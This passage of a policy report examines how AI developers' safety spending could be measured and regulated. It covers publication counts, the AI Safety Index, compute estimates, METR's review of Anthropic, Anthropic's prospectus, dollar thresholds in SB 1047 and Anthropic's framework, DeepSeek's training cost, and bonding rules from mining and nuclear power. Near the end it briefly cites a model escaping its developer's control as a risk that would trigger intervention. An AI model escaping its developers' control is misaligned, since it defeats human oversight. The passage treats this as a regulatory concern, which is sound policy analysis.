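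Finke himself says the link between this measure and what he wanted to know is dubious. It counts a short blog post and a two-year project equally. Readers also pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate site that he had not searched, and that DeepMind's total includes a lot of science unrelated to language models. The most serious objection was that companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor's models. Suppose a company completes ten safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety would make up 40% of its publications but 10% of its projects. A company that began publishing less of its capabilities research would therefore appear to be shifting towards safety, even if its mix of projects stayed the same.

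The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) avoids the problem of measuring shares of spending or compute by grading what companies do. Seven outside experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and support for outside safety research. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company that uses a small budget effectively could score higher than one that spends a large budget on research it keeps secret. The grades also depend partly on what companies choose to disclose. Only five of the nine answered the survey, although the reviewers had public evidence for all of them.

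Estimates of chip use can supply the total needed to calculate a developer's safety share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and for serving customers. A regulator could use such an estimate to notice that a developer had left chips out of its total, but not to tell safety experiments from other experiments on the same chips.

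An evaluator inside the company can see much more than one outside it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and let them monitor figures such as its division of compute. METR's study of Anthropic suggests how this might work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks and that METR also interviewed employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to advertise this finding while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

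METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models, and Anthropic invited it in this case. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could report the acceleration. The study examined the speed of progress, so the 6% safety share still depends on Anthropic's own count. Evaluators with the same access could check that share by reclassifying a random sample of the projects from that week.

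### The Anthropic prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. A prospectus should be more reliable than a blog post, because US law makes a company liable to investors for important false statements in it. Anthropic's has 318 pages, nearly 100 of them about risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

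Anthropic does not appear to report safety spending separately from other research spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the September draft did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. The draft warned investors that the returns on this spending were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and researchers. The Indian Express' description of the public version gives figures for computing costs, losses and customers, but none for safety.

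Spending on safety compute can be roughly estimated from other figures. The prospectus gives $8.95bn of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on research compute in 2025 and $2.7bn on serving customers, so research took about 60% of the total. If that split still held in 2026, research compute cost about $5.4bn in six months, and 6% of that is about $320m. This would be 3.6% of all the company's compute spending, about a seventh of the AI Futures Project's 25%. The estimate applies a share from one week in July to the whole half-year and excludes the salaries of safety staff.

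Epoch's figures for 2025 imply $6.8bn of compute and $9.7bn of total expenses, while the accounts in the company's prospectus show $7.33bn and $12.65bn. Epoch's estimates were therefore 7% too low for compute and 23% too low overall. Epoch calculated the total from a reported loss that excluded depreciation, which may explain part of the larger gap. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, also published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch divided their spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but its breakdown has no category for safety.

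A spending figure would omit some of the cost of safety even if the accounts had a line for it. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is between $1.7bn and $2.3bn, based on revenue of $16.3bn in the first half and the $16.8bn that the blogger thezvi reports for the third quarter. If Anthropic had cut these customers off sooner, it would have given up some of this revenue without increasing its safety spending. Such choices would not count towards a quota for safety spending.

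An investor may see a large safety budget as a drag on profits, while a regulator or a worried employee may see it as a reason to trust the company. thezvi thinks that in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal company.

### Thresholds in dollars

California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have combined a compute threshold with a financial one. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, if that computation cost more than $100m. The cost was to be calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

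This rule fixes the amount of computing that the developer must price, but leaves room to argue about the price. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140m at $2 an hour and $98m at $1.40. A developer that took its average from long-term contracts could reach a lower price than one that used short-term rates, and so might fall outside the law. Since a model had to meet both conditions, falling chip prices would also have exempted more models from the bill, regardless of their capabilities. A regulator could remove this discretion by publishing an official price every quarter. The AI Kill Switch Act's test also uses US cloud prices, so it would require the same decision about which price to use.

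Anthropic's framework of June 2026 relies more heavily on a company's accounts. It would cover developers of very large models with $500m of AI revenue or $1bn of AI research spending a year. Revenue is the more reliable figure, because customers have their own records of what they paid and a company that wants to sell shares has a reason to make revenue look high. Since any such developer with revenue above $500m is covered whatever it reports about research, the research test matters mainly for companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little.

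Suppose such a company pays its researchers $400m and spends $1bn on chips, 65% of it for research. Its research spending is $1,050m, so the rules apply. If it counts the coding agents its engineers use, which take 7% of the chip time, as a general business expense instead, the figure falls to $980m and the rules no longer apply. Its financial auditor might accept either treatment, since total costs and profit would be the same.

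According to Baker Botts, Anthropic has since drafted a bill based on this framework and shared it with members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each covered developer. If the bill kept the framework's thresholds, a company that reported figures just below them would avoid these reviews, as it could with a compute threshold.

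More frequent disclosure would make late changes of classification easier to spot. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, a proposal posted online, would require developers to publish their compute spending every day. It predicts that some would disguise spending on advanced AI as spending on other products, and relies on severe penalties for executives to prevent outright fraud. A company that stopped classifying its coding agents as research at the end of the year would at least have to explain why it had reported them differently for months.

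### What DeepSeek's $5.6m left out

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost $5.576m to train. It calculated this by multiplying the 2.788 million hours that training took on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many commentators compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending and concluded that DeepSeek had matched them for almost nothing.

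DeepSeek's reported total is plausible for the V3 training run. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported hours would be enough if the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, which would have made it even easier to finish the run in that time.

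DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covered only the official training of V3, and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Because the figure was based on a price per chip-hour, it also excluded salaries and any data purchases. The total doesn't show how much money a company needs before it can attempt such a run. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6bn, nearly 300 times the published training cost. Those servers could train many models and serve customers for years, so attributing their full cost to V3 would be just as misleading.

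Another Chinese developer's accounts suggest how large the omitted research spending can be. Z.ai spent $183m on research compute in the first half of 2025, about 33 times DeepSeek's figure for one run. The companies are different, so we can't infer the cost of V3's experiments from this, but it shows that the cost of a final run is a poor guide to a research budget.

A law with a $100m threshold has to specify which of these quantities counts. If a developer spends $90m on experiments and $40m on the final run, the model is below the threshold when only the final run counts and above it when the experiments count too. The final run is easier to verify because it has a start, an end and a log. Counting experiments would require the developer to decide which model each one was for, and it could assign an expensive failed experiment to a project that it later cancelled.

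### Estimates of harm

An estimate of what might go wrong can also determine how much a company has to pay. Before mining on US federal land, a company must provide a financial guarantee, such as a bond, that will pay for restoring the land if the company doesn't. The company estimates the cost, and the Bureau of Land Management reviews the estimate and sets the amount. The estimate must assume that the government will hire an outside contractor to do the work. Otherwise a company could base it on the lower cost of using its own staff and machines, which wouldn't be available if it went bankrupt.

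Companies have an incentive to estimate low. Suppose restoring a site will cost $50m and a bond costs 2% of its value each year. A company that persuades the bureau to accept an estimate of $30m saves $400,000 a year, and if it goes bankrupt, the public has to pay the other $20m. A company that expects to stay in business has less to gain, since it will eventually pay the full cost.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these guarantees in 2008. Operators had provided about $982m for 1,463 mining operations. The bureau had identified 52 operations whose guarantees were too small and put the total shortfall at $28m, but the GAO put it at $61m for the same operations. The bureau's figure was lower because it had let surpluses at some operations offset shortfalls at others, although a bond for one mine can't pay to restore another.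 The GAO compared the guarantees with estimated costs, so if the estimates were too low, the real shortfall was larger.

A regulated party's own estimate is sometimes higher than the regulator's. Owners of US nuclear power stations must set money aside for dismantling them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a formula to set the minimum. In 2012 the GAO compared this formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the formula gave only 57% to 76% of the detailed figure. A regulator that replaces the owner's estimate with a simple formula may therefore end up with less money set aside.

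No AI law adopted by the EU, California or New York requires a developer to post a bond or buy insurance in proportion to its own estimate of the harm its models could do. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to using such an estimate, but as a trigger for intervention. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1bn of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, so the developer's estimate would not decide the case, but the developer would hold much of the evidence.

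If a law did require insurance, the insurer would have its own reason to estimate the harm carefully, because it would lose money by charging too little. But it would be concerned only with losses up to the policy's limit. If the policy paid at most $1bn, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $2bn disaster as in a $200bn one, so its price would reveal little about how far losses might exceed the limit. Insurers also have no comparable losses to learn from, because no AI incident disclosed so far has caused $1bn of damage or widespread deaths. The cost of restoring a mine is easier to estimate, since engineers can calculate it from the volume of earth to move and the price of moving it.

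Under the AI Futures Project's most ambitious option, several independent assessors, rather than the developer, would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The assessors would have the same access as employees. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. The group admits that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe. Later events would provide little evidence that an estimate was too low, because a company with a true risk of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and one with a risk of 2% a month still has a 78% chance.
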